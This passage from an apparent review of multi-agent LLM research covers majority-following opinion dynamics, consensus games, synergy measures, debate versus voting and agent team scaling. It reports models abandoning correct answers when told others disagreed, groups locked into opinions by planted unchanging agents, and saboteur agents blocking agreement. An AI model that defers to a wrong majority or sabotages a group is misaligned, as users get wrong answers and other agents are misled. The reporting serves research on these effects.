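An evenly split group has *m* = 0, and a unanimous one has *m* = 1 or −1. The probability that an agent chooses A was close to:

P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(βm)]

The tanh function is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number *β*, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. An agent chooses at random when *β* = 0 and almost always joins the larger side when *β* is very high.

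Suppose 60% of a group supports A, so *m* = 0.2. With *β* = 1.5, the next agent chooses A about 65% of the time, which is more than 60%, so the majority tends to grow. With *β* = 0.8, the next agent chooses A only 58% of the time, and the majority tends to shrink.

To find where this process ends, count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. An agent's average choice is then P(m) − [1 − P(m)] = tanh(βm). Each update therefore pulls *m* toward tanh(βm), and the group settles where the two are equal:

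m = tanh(βm)

An even split, *m* = 0, always solves this equation. Near zero, tanh(βm) is almost equal to βm, so a small majority shrinks if *β* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Putting a starting value into the right-hand side repeatedly shows what happens:

- For *β* = 0.8, even a large majority of *m* = 0.9 falls to 0.62, 0.46, 0.35 and eventually zero. There is no consensus.
- For *β* = 1.5, a small majority of *m* = 0.1 grows to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32 and eventually about 0.86. About 93% of agents are then on one side.

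The same equation describes a simple magnet, in which each atom tends to point the same way as the rest. Physicists have described human opinions in similar terms since the 1970s (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, *Opinion dynamics*, 2026).

A group of 50 agents at *m* = 0.86 would have three or four dissenters at any time. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that a group quickly becomes unanimous only if *β* exceeds about ½ ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. At high *β*, the expected number of dissenters is about N · e^(−2β), which falls to one at this threshold. The threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

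Larger groups therefore need a stronger majority force, but for most models the force weakens as the group grows. The estimated limit is the group size at which the force drops below the threshold. Beyond that size, the time needed to agree grows exponentially.

| Model | Estimated largest group that can agree |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 |
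| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000, the largest size tested |

All of these models are from 2024. Limits rose steeply with scores on MMLU and other benchmarks, but that trend is based on fewer than ten models, and the time 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents took to agree comes from a single run. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) reports De Marzo as saying that every model followed the same law. The 2025 preprint describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception, since it sometimes went against a small majority.

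The comparison with people is the least convincing part of the study. It uses Dunbar's number, an estimate that a person can maintain about 150 to 200 social relationships, but reading a list of 1,000 letters is very different from maintaining 1,000 relationships. The University of Konstanz's press release, *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, illustrates the comparison with a large group planning a restaurant visit. People in such a group have different tastes and schedules, whereas the agents had no preferences to compromise on.

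### When agents fail to agree

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) told agents to reach agreement, but the results were poor. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and no number was better than any other. In every round, all the agents proposed a number at the same time, gave a short public reason and read one another's proposals. They then voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two thirds voted to stop or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid only if every agent had the same number and at least one had started with it.

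In 600 runs without hostile agents, groups reached valid agreement 41.6% of the time. Most of the groups that failed ran out of time. Groups using Qwen3-14B succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 15.8% for groups using the smaller Qwen3-8B. Success also fell from 46.6% with 4 agents to 33.3% with 16.

Warning agents in the prompt that saboteurs might be present lowered the success rate even when there were none. Groups using Qwen3-14B succeeded 75.4% of the time without this warning and 59.1% with it. Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to groups of eight honest agents. Even one sharply reduced the success rate. Saboteurs mostly prevented agreement and rarely steered the group to an invalid number.

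Ordinary software could solve the version without saboteurs in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest starting number. Each LLM agent could see all the proposals and could have followed such a rule, but the agents had not agreed beforehand on which rule to use.

### Why the results conflict

The three experiments share the aim of agreement on something arbitrary, but they differ in almost everything else:

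| | Flint Ashery and colleagues | De Marzo and colleagues | Berdoz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | 2 to 26 names | 2 letters | 51 numbers |
| What an agent sees | Its own recent interactions | Everyone's current choice | Everyone's latest proposal and reason |
| Goal in the prompt | Earn points by matching a partner | None | Agreement by the whole group |
| Agents that choose at once | 2 | 1 | All |
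| How a run ends | A program detects agreement | A program detects agreement | The agents vote to stop |
| Largest group | 200 | 1,000 | 16 |

With 51 numbers to choose from, four agents all start with different numbers almost 90% of the time, so there is often no majority to follow. Because the agents choose simultaneously, two of them can adopt each other's numbers and still disagree. The agents in the number game must also recognize that they have agreed and vote to stop. Counting how many groups had already converged when time ran out would show how much this last step matters.

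Weaker models are another likely cause. De Marzo and colleagues found that less capable models agree only in small groups, and the two Qwen models are much smaller than GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably are. But model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because later work by De Marzo's team included Qwen3-14B and found that nearly all combinations of model and topic followed the same kind of majority law in groups of 50. The number of options cannot fully explain the conflict either, since agents in the naming game agreed on one of 26 letters.

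Group size may have affected the experiments differently because of how much each agent has to read. In the naming game, an agent considers only a few past interactions, however large the group is. In the other two experiments, it reads information about every other agent, and agreement became harder as groups grew.

De Marzo told Dolan that adding goals or rewards should make coordination easier. The number game is a reason to doubt this, because its prompt set agreement as the goal and told agents to look at what most others were proposing. It doesn't refute his claim, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. A better test would run the same models in both experiments and change one feature at a time.

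### Agreement on a wrong answer

De Marzo cautions that agreement is only "a basic ingredient", and this applies even when agents agree reliably. When a question has a right answer, agents that follow the majority make correlated errors, which make a vote less useful.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied what happens when agents have preferences of their own. They used nine newer models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, from "cats" and "dogs" to positions on immigration. The majority law needed one more number, *h*, for a model's preference:

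P(m) = ½ · [1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

The preference acts like a constant added to the majority. Suppose A is correct, *β* is 3 and *h* is 0.2. When the group is evenly split, an agent chooses the correct answer 77% of the time. When 90% of the group supports the wrong answer, it chooses correctly only 3% of the time. The group then settles with about 99% of agents choosing the wrong answer, although each agent has a preference for the correct one.

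In groups of 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B, the agents preferred "gender self-identification" to "biological sex classification", and groups that started evenly split always moved toward it. When 90% of the agents started with "biological sex classification", virtually every group stayed with that opinion. Groups choosing between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels" always returned to renewable energy, because the agents' preference for it was strong enough to overcome a majority for fossil fuels.

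A group can stay on the side it would not otherwise choose only if *β*, the strength of conformity, is above 1 and *h*, the strength of preference, is small enough. The limit on *h* rises from about 0.14 at *β* = 1.5 to 0.43 at *β* = 3, so stronger conformity can override stronger preferences. By this calculation, groups using Gemma 3 27B could get trapped on more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini.

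A group can also stay stuck in an opinion after the agents that caused it are removed. On the gender question, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50, then removed them after the group had switched. The group kept its new opinion, though none of its agents remembered the removed ones. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

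"Misalignment" is a strong word for the title to use, since it mostly means that a group has departed from its model's usual preference, which may be about dogs or pizza. Flint and colleagues, who use the word similarly, say their usage does not directly correspond to conflict with human values. The mechanism could still cause harm. ScienceAlert gives the example of coding agents that keep choosing an inefficient function because it is already common in the code.

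Dolan describes another preprint by members of De Marzo's team, which adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s. Models had to judge, for example, which of two lines matched a third in length. They were always right when tested alone, but began to give wrong answers after they were told in the prompt that other participants had done so.

### What makes the agents conform

The prompt may explain the agreement. An agent that sees only a list of other agents' choices and must pick one has little else to base its choice on. LLMs also tend to continue patterns in their input, so a list full of "k" might make "k" the likely reply without any social influence.

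De Marzo and colleagues tried five wordings of the prompt, some calling the other agents "friends" and some "people". GPT-4 Turbo behaved much the same with all of them, but two substantially changed Llama 3 70B's behavior. They also asked models to name the most common letter in a list, with no mention of people. On the harder version, with 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%. So GPT-3.5 Turbo could usually identify the majority but didn't follow it.

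They consider this a strong indication that the social nature of the prompt causes the effect. The test does show that conformity is not limited by an inability to count. But it changed two things at once, removing the people and telling the model to report the majority. A prompt that removed the people but left the model free to choose would separate social influence from pattern-copying.

Models could have learned to defer to others from training on human text. In the line-matching study, models conformed more when the prompt described the other participants as "scientists" or "judges" than as "kids" or "chatbots". Simply copying a pattern would not explain that difference, though deferring to experts can be sensible.

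Instruction tuning probably contributes as well. Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated part of the naming game with a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning. After a match, this model kept the successful name only 47% or 69% of the time, depending on the name, while the tuned model kept it about 99% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the untuned model ran in a compressed form and used different names. But it suggests that training on text prediction alone does not produce the tendency to keep a successful name, which lets names spread so quickly.

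The 2026 study of opinion pairs comes closest of these experiments to a replication with newer models, although largely the same team ran it. De Marzo and colleagues switched reasoning off in the Qwen3 models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, set it to the minimum in GPT-5 mini, and told every agent to reply with only an opinion. Running the same prompts with reasoning switched on would show whether a model still joins the majority when it can first consider whether the majority is right.

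## Statistical tests of whether a group is more than its members

When fifty agents all follow the majority, asking all of them reveals no more than asking one. But a group can also have synergy, meaning that it carries information none of its members has. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used tests from information theory to look for synergy in groups of LLM agents. The paper reported signs of it, but they were faint in most groups and changed with the method of analysis.

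### Mutual information, redundancy and synergy

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Researchers usually measure it in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty. For a source X and an outcome Y:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y before learning X, and H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. If Y is a fair coin toss, a source X that always reveals the result gives 1 bit of information, one that is right 75% of the time gives only about 0.19 bits, and an unrelated one gives 0.

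Two sources of information can complement or duplicate each other. Suppose each of two agents holds an independent, fair random bit, and the outcome is the exclusive-or of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees one bit has only an even chance of guessing the outcome, but someone who sees both knows it. If instead both bits equal the outcome, either one reveals it and the other adds nothing.

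| Information about the outcome | Exclusive-or | Both bits equal the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First bit alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Second bit alone | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Both bits together | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Type of information | All synergy | All redundancy |

Most cases are mixtures. Partial information decomposition, which Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed in 2010, divides what two sources reveal into redundancy, synergy and the information unique to each source:

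I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy

I(X₁; Y) = redundancy + unique₁

I(X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₂

Researchers can estimate the three quantities on the left from data, but the right side has four unknowns, so they have to define one of them separately. Riedl and Rosas (2026) say in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that a common choice is to set redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Other definitions give different answers. For example, if the outcome is 1 only when both bits are 1, the common choice gives 0.5 bits of synergy, while another method that Riedl and Rosas describe gives 0.31.

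The common choice can also report synergy where most people would see none. Suppose the outcome is a list of two unrelated bits, one from each source. Because each source supplies 1 bit, the formula sets redundancy at 1 bit, although the sources have nothing in common. The list contains 2 bits, so the formula counts the remaining bit as synergy. Riedl and Rosas warn that this measure can report redundancy between uncorrelated sources.

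### A score for the whole group

The number of terms grows so quickly with the number of sources that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more. For groups of ten, Riedl used a simpler score that compares how well the whole group predicts its own next state with how well the members predict it separately:

score = I(whole now; whole next) − Σ I(member k now; whole next)

Suppose the state of the whole alternates between 0 and 1, so its present value gives 1 bit of information about the next. In the exclusive-or case, two members' bits vary at random, except that they match in one round and differ in the next. Neither bit alone helps predict the next state of the whole, so the score is 1 − (0 + 0) = +1. If both members' bits always equal the state of the whole, each predicts its next state perfectly, and the score is 1 − (1 + 1) = −1.

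A group can have synergy and still get a negative score, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every member who has it. Suppose three members share one bit and each also holds a private random bit. The state of the whole consists of the shared bit and whether the private bits add up to an odd or even number. If this state determines the next one, the whole predicts 2 bits and each member predicts 1. The score is 2 − 3 = −1, even though the odd-or-even bit can be predicted only from all three members together.

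### The guessing game

In Riedl's game, each agent picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Agents cannot communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how large the group is. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

In a web summary of the paper, Riedl (2026) gives the example of ten agents whose guesses must add up to 55. If all guess 5, the total is 50, and if all guess 6, it is 60. Identical agents can therefore alternate between too low and too high indefinitely. The group succeeds if, for instance, half guess 5 and half guess 6.

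The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups in each of three conditions:

- **Plain:** the prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range.
- **Persona:** each agent also received an invented identity, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music.
- **Theory of mind:** agents with personas were also told to think about what the others might guess.

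The theory-of-mind prompt told agents to consider whether others were guessing high or low and also to "adapt your own adjustment to complement the group". If agents took on complementary roles in this condition, they were doing what the prompt had asked for.

### What the shuffling tests found

A positive score could arise by chance, so Riedl compared each group with shuffled versions of its own data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the round's total but removes the link between agents and their guesses, so an agent that always guessed low no longer does. The other rearranges the rounds in short blocks, which disrupts timing. The p-value is the share of shuffled versions that score at least as high as the real group, so a low value means that a score that high would rarely arise by chance.

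Besides the group score, Riedl measured synergy between pairs of agents, meaning how much their current guesses jointly reveal about both agents' next guesses. Riedl also tested how well three agents together predict the group's next error, and whether the third adds any predictive information beyond the best pair.

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group score above shuffled data | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
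| Groups with significant pair synergy (p < 0.05) | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the next error | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Third agent adds to the best pair | Slightly (p = 0.026) | About zero | About zero |

The theory-of-mind prompt clearly affected the groups, mainly by making them more predictable. Three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error much better, while evidence of pair synergy was weaker than in the other conditions. Since a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair, Riedl concludes that these groups were stable because their members aligned with the same feedback, which made them "robust but informationally redundant". This fits poorly with the web summary, where Riedl describes both the group score and pair synergy as significantly higher under theory of mind.

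Agents differed in consistent ways, with some tending to guess higher than others. These differences were more common with personas and most common with the theory-of-mind prompt.

### How a pooled result can be so significant

For the group score, about 3.5% of the 600 groups had a p-value below 0.05, less than the roughly 5% expected by chance. Yet when Riedl pooled all the p-values, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶.

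The pooling used Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values:

F = −2 · Σ ln(pᵢ)

If there is no effect and the test is well calibrated, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each group adds 2 to F on average. For 600 groups, F should be about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. A pooled p-value of 10⁻¹⁶ requires an F of about 1,650. If every group had p = 0.25, F would be 1,664, and the pooled p-value would be below 10⁻¹⁶ even though no single group came close to significance.

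A few strongly synergistic groups cannot explain the result. About 21 groups had p-values below 0.05. Even if all 21 had p = 0.001, the lowest value that 1,000 shuffles normally give, and the rest were spread evenly above 0.05, F would be only about 1,265. So unless the software recorded some p-values as exactly zero, many groups must have had moderately low ones. The scores fit this explanation. After Riedl removed time trends, the median group scored only 0.07 above its shuffled data, and at least a quarter of groups scored below theirs.

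This pattern could mean that most groups had a little synergy but each game was too short to show it. It could also mean that shuffling changed something other than synergy, such as each agent's tendency to repeat itself. Pooling 600 groups would make either effect highly significant, and Fisher's method cannot distinguish between them.

The share of significant groups reveals little. With a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, 3.3% of groups had p-values below 0.05, almost the same as with GPT-4.1, but the pooled p-value was 1. A pooled value that close to 1 is also very unlikely if the individual p-values are evenly spread. It suggests that these groups tended to score lower than their shuffled data, perhaps because the formula subtracts redundancy so heavily.

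### Results that depend on the baseline

More groups passed the pair test individually, about 32% overall, but this test has a different weakness. Its target is a list of two agents' next guesses, much like the list of two unrelated bits above, and Riedl's main redundancy measure, though not the common choice, gives the same answer for that list. Two agents that never influence each other could therefore show synergy just because each tends to repeat its own behavior. Shuffling the rounds also removes much of that repetition, so real groups could score higher than their shuffled data for this reason alone.

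Riedl tried to remove such effects in two ways. One was to subtract each agent's time trend. The other was to subtract the behavior of simulated agents that follow binary search mechanically and do not coordinate. The main analysis had sorted guesses into only two categories, high and low, which can itself inflate synergy. With three categories, the p-values for pair synergy were:

| Baseline | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
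|---|---|---|---|
| Time trends removed | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Simulated binary search removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

The two baselines support opposite conclusions. Riedl considers the simulated agents the stricter baseline and concludes that only theory-of-mind groups had synergy beyond what independent agents would produce. In this reading, the value of 0.991 comes from too little data for three categories. That may be right, but the case for synergy in theory-of-mind groups then depends heavily on a p-value of 0.025 from one of several possible analyses. The group score was more robust and stayed significant in all three conditions when the analysis used three categories and removed time trends.

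### Did synergy help the groups succeed?

Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. In an earlier set of 7,150 games with 3 to 15 agents, each additional agent lowered the odds of success by about 8%. At that rate, going from three agents to ten cuts the odds by 44%.

More randomness in the agents' choices improved the odds, presumably because it stopped identical agents from all making the same move.

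Riedl also tested whether synergy was linked to success in the main experiment. Groups that solve the game stop playing, so failing groups have more time to develop synergy, which could make synergy look harmful. To avoid this, Riedl measured synergy only over the first ten rounds and adjusted for groups that had already finished. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs both a shared goal and different contributions, although a correlation cannot show that the combination caused success.

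A mediation analysis estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by about 3 percentage points through increased synergy, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 7 points and p = 0.053. The result is inconclusive, and it is hard to reconcile with the pair test, in which the same prompt produced the fewest groups with significant synergy.

The experiment did not compare teams with a lone agent, and Riedl states that it was not meant to show that teams do better. They almost certainly would not on this task, which is hard because ten agents share control of one number. Their guesses can add up to at most 500, and a single agent allowed to guess the total directly could find any number from 0 to 500 by binary search in at most nine tries.

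### Other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved, plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Games solved, persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Games solved, theory of mind | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Group score, pooled p | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.66 | 0.0002 |
| Pair synergy, pooled p | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

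All four models did better with personas than without, but adding the theory-of-mind instruction lowered the success rate in three of them. Gemini groups solved the most games. Their pooled group score was not significant, but a separate test of the typical group was significant in both persona conditions.

Qwen3 agents often got stuck in their reasoning. An agent told that 8 was too low and 9 too high would search for a whole number in between, without realizing that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl reduced the problem by telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they noticed themselves reconsidering more than once. That instruction may also have made the groups more stable, so the Qwen3 results are not fully comparable with the other results.

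### Synergy without understanding or benefit

Two coins tossed in separate rooms carry 1 bit of synergy about whether they match, so synergy can exist without interaction or understanding. Riedl likewise cautions that synergy is a structural property that also occurs in simple systems, such as models of contagion, and does not imply sophisticated cognition.

A group can also show synergy without doing its task well. The group in the worked example with a score of +1 only alternated, so it would never hit the target in the guessing game. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents passed the pooled test for pair synergy but failed at least 86% of their games.

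Riedl and Rosas nevertheless propose calling a system emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. They say this standard avoids a weakness of Wei and colleagues' definition of "emergent abilities" because it doesn't depend on how researchers score performance. But it does depend on what researchers count as the parts, which outcome and time step they choose, and how they define redundancy. They acknowledge that the theory doesn't settle these choices and ask researchers to report alternatives. They also want evidence that synergy comes from interaction and not from shared cues, which is hard to provide for a game in which every agent gets the same feedback.

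Their theory also implies that identical, synchronized parts can provide only redundancy. Yet the lowest p-value for the GPT-4.1 group score came from the plain condition, where ten copies of one model had the same instructions. Random sampling can make the copies behave differently, but such differences fall far short of the division of labor that "synergy" suggests.

Applying these measures to ordinary agent teams would be harder still, because their agents produce text rather than the single numbers used in Riedl's game. *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm* (2026) lists the difficulties, including how to represent text as data and how to estimate information when there are so many possible outputs.

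### Simpler measures and a human comparison

Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026), in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*, studied the same kind of game without measuring synergy. They compared LLM groups with earlier data from human groups of the same sizes, playing for the same targets. In some games, players learned only whether the total was too high or too low, and in others they learned the exact error. Each game lasted at most 15 rounds, and unsolved games counted as 15. The table gives the average number of rounds when models reasoned step by step:

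| Group size | Feedback | People | Range across four LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players | Too high or too low | 9.3 | 6.7–8.1 |
| 2–3 players | Exact error | 4.3 | 5.0–10.3 |
| 10–17 players | Too high or too low | 12.9 | 12.6–14.6 |
| 10–17 players | Exact error | 11.1 | 12.0–15.0 |

LLMs were faster than people in small groups with simple feedback, but they made poor use of the exact error when they were given it. On average, they overcorrected by about 39%, while people corrected only about 77% of the error. People improved over repeated games, but most LLM groups barely did.

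The clearest difference was in how often players changed their guess. In games with exact feedback, 19% of players in the large human groups kept the same number throughout, which left fewer people to coordinate. No LLM agent did this. Mixing different models made behavior more varied but did not improve results, and in small groups, instructions to develop consistent roles had no systematic benefit. Both results are a reason to doubt that the differences between agents in Riedl's experiment were useful, although his experiment used different prompts and mostly different models.

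Maini and colleagues then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to keep its guess more often. Groups did best at intermediate stages of this training, when agents sometimes changed their guess and sometimes kept it. Counting how often agents change their guesses is much cruder than measuring synergy, but researchers could use it to find a behavior to alter to improve performance.

Synergy measures can also lead to such experiments. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) measured synergy between components inside single models. Riedl and Rosas report that disabling the most synergistic components harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling redundant ones. A comparable experiment on a group could swap two agents' game histories halfway through and measure whether the group then solves fewer games. The swap would disrupt the agents' roles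 without changing what either agent can do.

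## Do groups of agents solve more than one agent with the same budget?

Riedl's groups showed signs of synergy, but the experiment didn't compare them with a single agent. Other researchers have made that comparison and found that the result depends heavily on the task. On short questions, a simple vote does about as well as a discussion. On longer tasks, teams have done much better than a single agent when the work divides into separate parts, and much worse when each step depends on the one before.

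### Debate on short questions

In 2023 Yilun Du and four colleagues proposed multi-agent debate. Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then rereads the question along with all the answers and is prompted to revise its own, using the others as advice. After a few rounds of revision, the most common answer becomes the final one.

Debate therefore includes a vote, which might account for its benefits. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, separated the two by counting the votes of five agents before any discussion and again after several rounds. They used two small models on seven benchmarks, with 100 to 300 questions from each. The table gives average accuracy:

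| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, vote only | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Five agents, two rounds of debate, then vote | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Five agents, five rounds of debate, then vote | 70.5% | 67.6% |

The comparison favors debate, since five agents produce 15 answers over two rounds and only five when they simply vote.

Voting's lead over debate varies by model and benchmark, however. With Qwen, voting beat two rounds of debate by 23 points on arithmetic and by 5 points on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. The two methods tied on one of the other five benchmarks, and debate led by 1 to 3 points on the other four. With Llama, voting won on five of the seven benchmarks. In a further test with three GPT-4 agents, the methods scored within two points of each other on all four benchmarks used. These results are good evidence that debate adds little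 to a vote on such questions, but weaker evidence that debate does harm, because most of the harm was on the two tests with numerical answers.

### Why discussion might not help on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of debate:

1. Each agent gives every possible answer some weight. Its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight.
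2. All agents answer at random according to those chances.
3. Each agent looks at the answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it.
4. The agents answer again with the new weights.

Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time, and each answer an agent gives adds 1 to that answer's weight. If all five answer correctly, the weights become 8 and 2, and each agent's chance of being right rises to 80%. If only one does, the weights become 4 and 6, and the chance falls to 40%. On average, three of the five are right, which makes the weights 6 and 4 and leaves the chance at 60%.

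The same holds for any starting weights. If the total weight is *S*, the right answer's share is *p*, and each agent sees *n* answers, then:

expected new share = (S·p + n·p) / (S + n) = p

A martingale is a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. The result requires that each agent hears from agents that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. This is true of identical agents that all see one another's answers. Discussion may then move the group toward or away from the truth, but these effects cancel out on average.

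Choi and colleagues conclude that essentially all of the gain comes from the vote. In the example with five agents, discussion makes the vote slightly worse. A majority of the five is right 68.3% of the time before discussion and 66.7% of the time after one round, averaged over the round's possible outcomes. The accuracy drops because all the agents have the same new weights after the round, so if one has been misled by chance, they all have.

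The proof's weak point is its third step, which assumes that agents count answers without judging the reasons given for them. An agent that can recognize a valid correction would give right answers more weight than wrong ones, so its chance of being right would tend to rise. The proof therefore applies only if agents just count answers, and experiments are needed to test whether they do.

The experimental check only partly supports the model. Choi and colleagues measured how often individual Qwen agents were right after each round. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, accuracy was 79.0% after the first round and 78.7% after the fifth. On formal logic, it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. These figures also seem to leave out the largest change. A lone Qwen agent got 81% of the arithmetic questions right, but agents in a debate got only 54% right after the first round.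 If debate tended neither to raise nor to lower accuracy, it should not produce a drop that large.

Some of this loss may be due to the reply format rather than persuasion. The researchers limited each reply to 512 tokens and asked for the final answer in curly brackets at the end, so an agent discussing the others' answers could have run out of space or left out the brackets.

Their own results on GSM8K show how much such details matter. They scored Qwen's answers once with the method of the 2023 debate study, which tries to find the answer in free text, and once with the required format:

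| GSM8K | Answer found in free text | Answer in required format |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.2% | 87.1% |
| Vote only | 67.0% | 94.0% |
| Two rounds of debate | 75.3% | 88.7% |

Debate clearly beats voting with the earlier method but clearly loses to it with the new one. Some of the gains that earlier papers credited to debate may therefore have come from agents restating their answers in a form the scoring program could read.

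Choi and colleagues also tested ways to make discussion useful. In one version, agents stopped changing their answer once it was right, and average accuracy after five rounds rose to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% for a vote. This version requires the answer key, and a single agent with the key and the same number of attempts would also improve. But the result suggests that discussion helps more when agents have a reliable way to tell which answers to keep. When the researchers used the majority opinion instead of the key, debate improved but still did not beat a vote.

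### Claims for very large networks

Agents have little to divide among themselves when answering a short question. Longer work, such as writing software, leaves more room for teamwork, and some researchers have reported that performance keeps improving as the network of agents grows. The best-known case is MacNet, which Chen Qian and colleagues presented in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). MacNet has no central agent. *G-Memory* (2025) describes additional agents on the network's connections, each of which reads one agent's output and instructs the next agent accordingly.

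Qian and colleagues report that this supports collaboration among more than 1,000 agents and that irregular networks do better than regular ones. As agents were added, performance followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. They call the steep part "collaborative emergence" and say that it begins at a smaller scale than abilities emerge at in single models. This use of "emergence" applies the 2022 sense of "emergent" to the number of agents instead of the number of parameters, so here too a steep curve doesn't show what changed in the system.

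A larger network also does more work. If each agent improves on what the previous one produced, a thousand agents provide far more rounds of revision than ten. To separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of extra revision, researchers would have to let one agent revise its own work using as many tokens as the whole network.

On other tasks, larger networks do much worse. *AgentsNet* (2025) tests whether agents that can message only their neighbors can solve problems involving the whole network, such as choosing a single leader. With Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell steadily to near zero as networks grew from 20 to 100 agents.

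The results probably differ because in MacNet the next agent can still improve a poor contribution, while in a problem like choosing a leader, one agent's mistake can spoil the result. If every agent must be right, the chance of success falls as agents are added, just as the chance of getting a long sum right falls as digits are added. When each agent is independently right 97% of the time, a network of 20 succeeds 54% of the time and a network of 100 succeeds 5% of the time.

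*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams of agents building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent at around eight agents, and more in larger teams. This suggests a limit to how large a team can grow efficiently, but using fewer tokens per agent does not necessarily lead to better software.

### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, carried out a much broader comparison on long tasks. (They are not the Kim and colleagues who studied dialogue inside reasoning models.) They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

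- **Independent:** agents work alone, and a final step joins their outputs without voting or checking.
- **Centralized:** a coordinator divides the task, then checks and combines the results.
- **Decentralized:** all agents exchange messages for several rounds and settle on an answer.
- **Hybrid:** a coordinator directs the work, and agents can also message one another.

The study covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest of which are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With six benchmarks, and one model missing from two of them, this makes 260 combinations. Prompts and tools were the same throughout. To equalize the budget, the researchers gave a lone agent more steps and each team member fewer. The table gives average success rates:

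| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34% | 35% | 28% |

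Decentralized teams did best on WorkBench, at 66%, and on BrowseComp-Plus, at 35%. Across all benchmarks and kinds of team, the average relative change from using a team was −0.3%, so gains and losses nearly canceled out.

The records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. In PlanCraft, a lone agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the crafting grid and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless because looking up a recipe takes no time and every agent can see the inventory. In the finance tasks, by contrast, one agent could read news while another read company filings and a third studied the effect on operations. A lone agent had to do this work in sequence and tended to cover too little.

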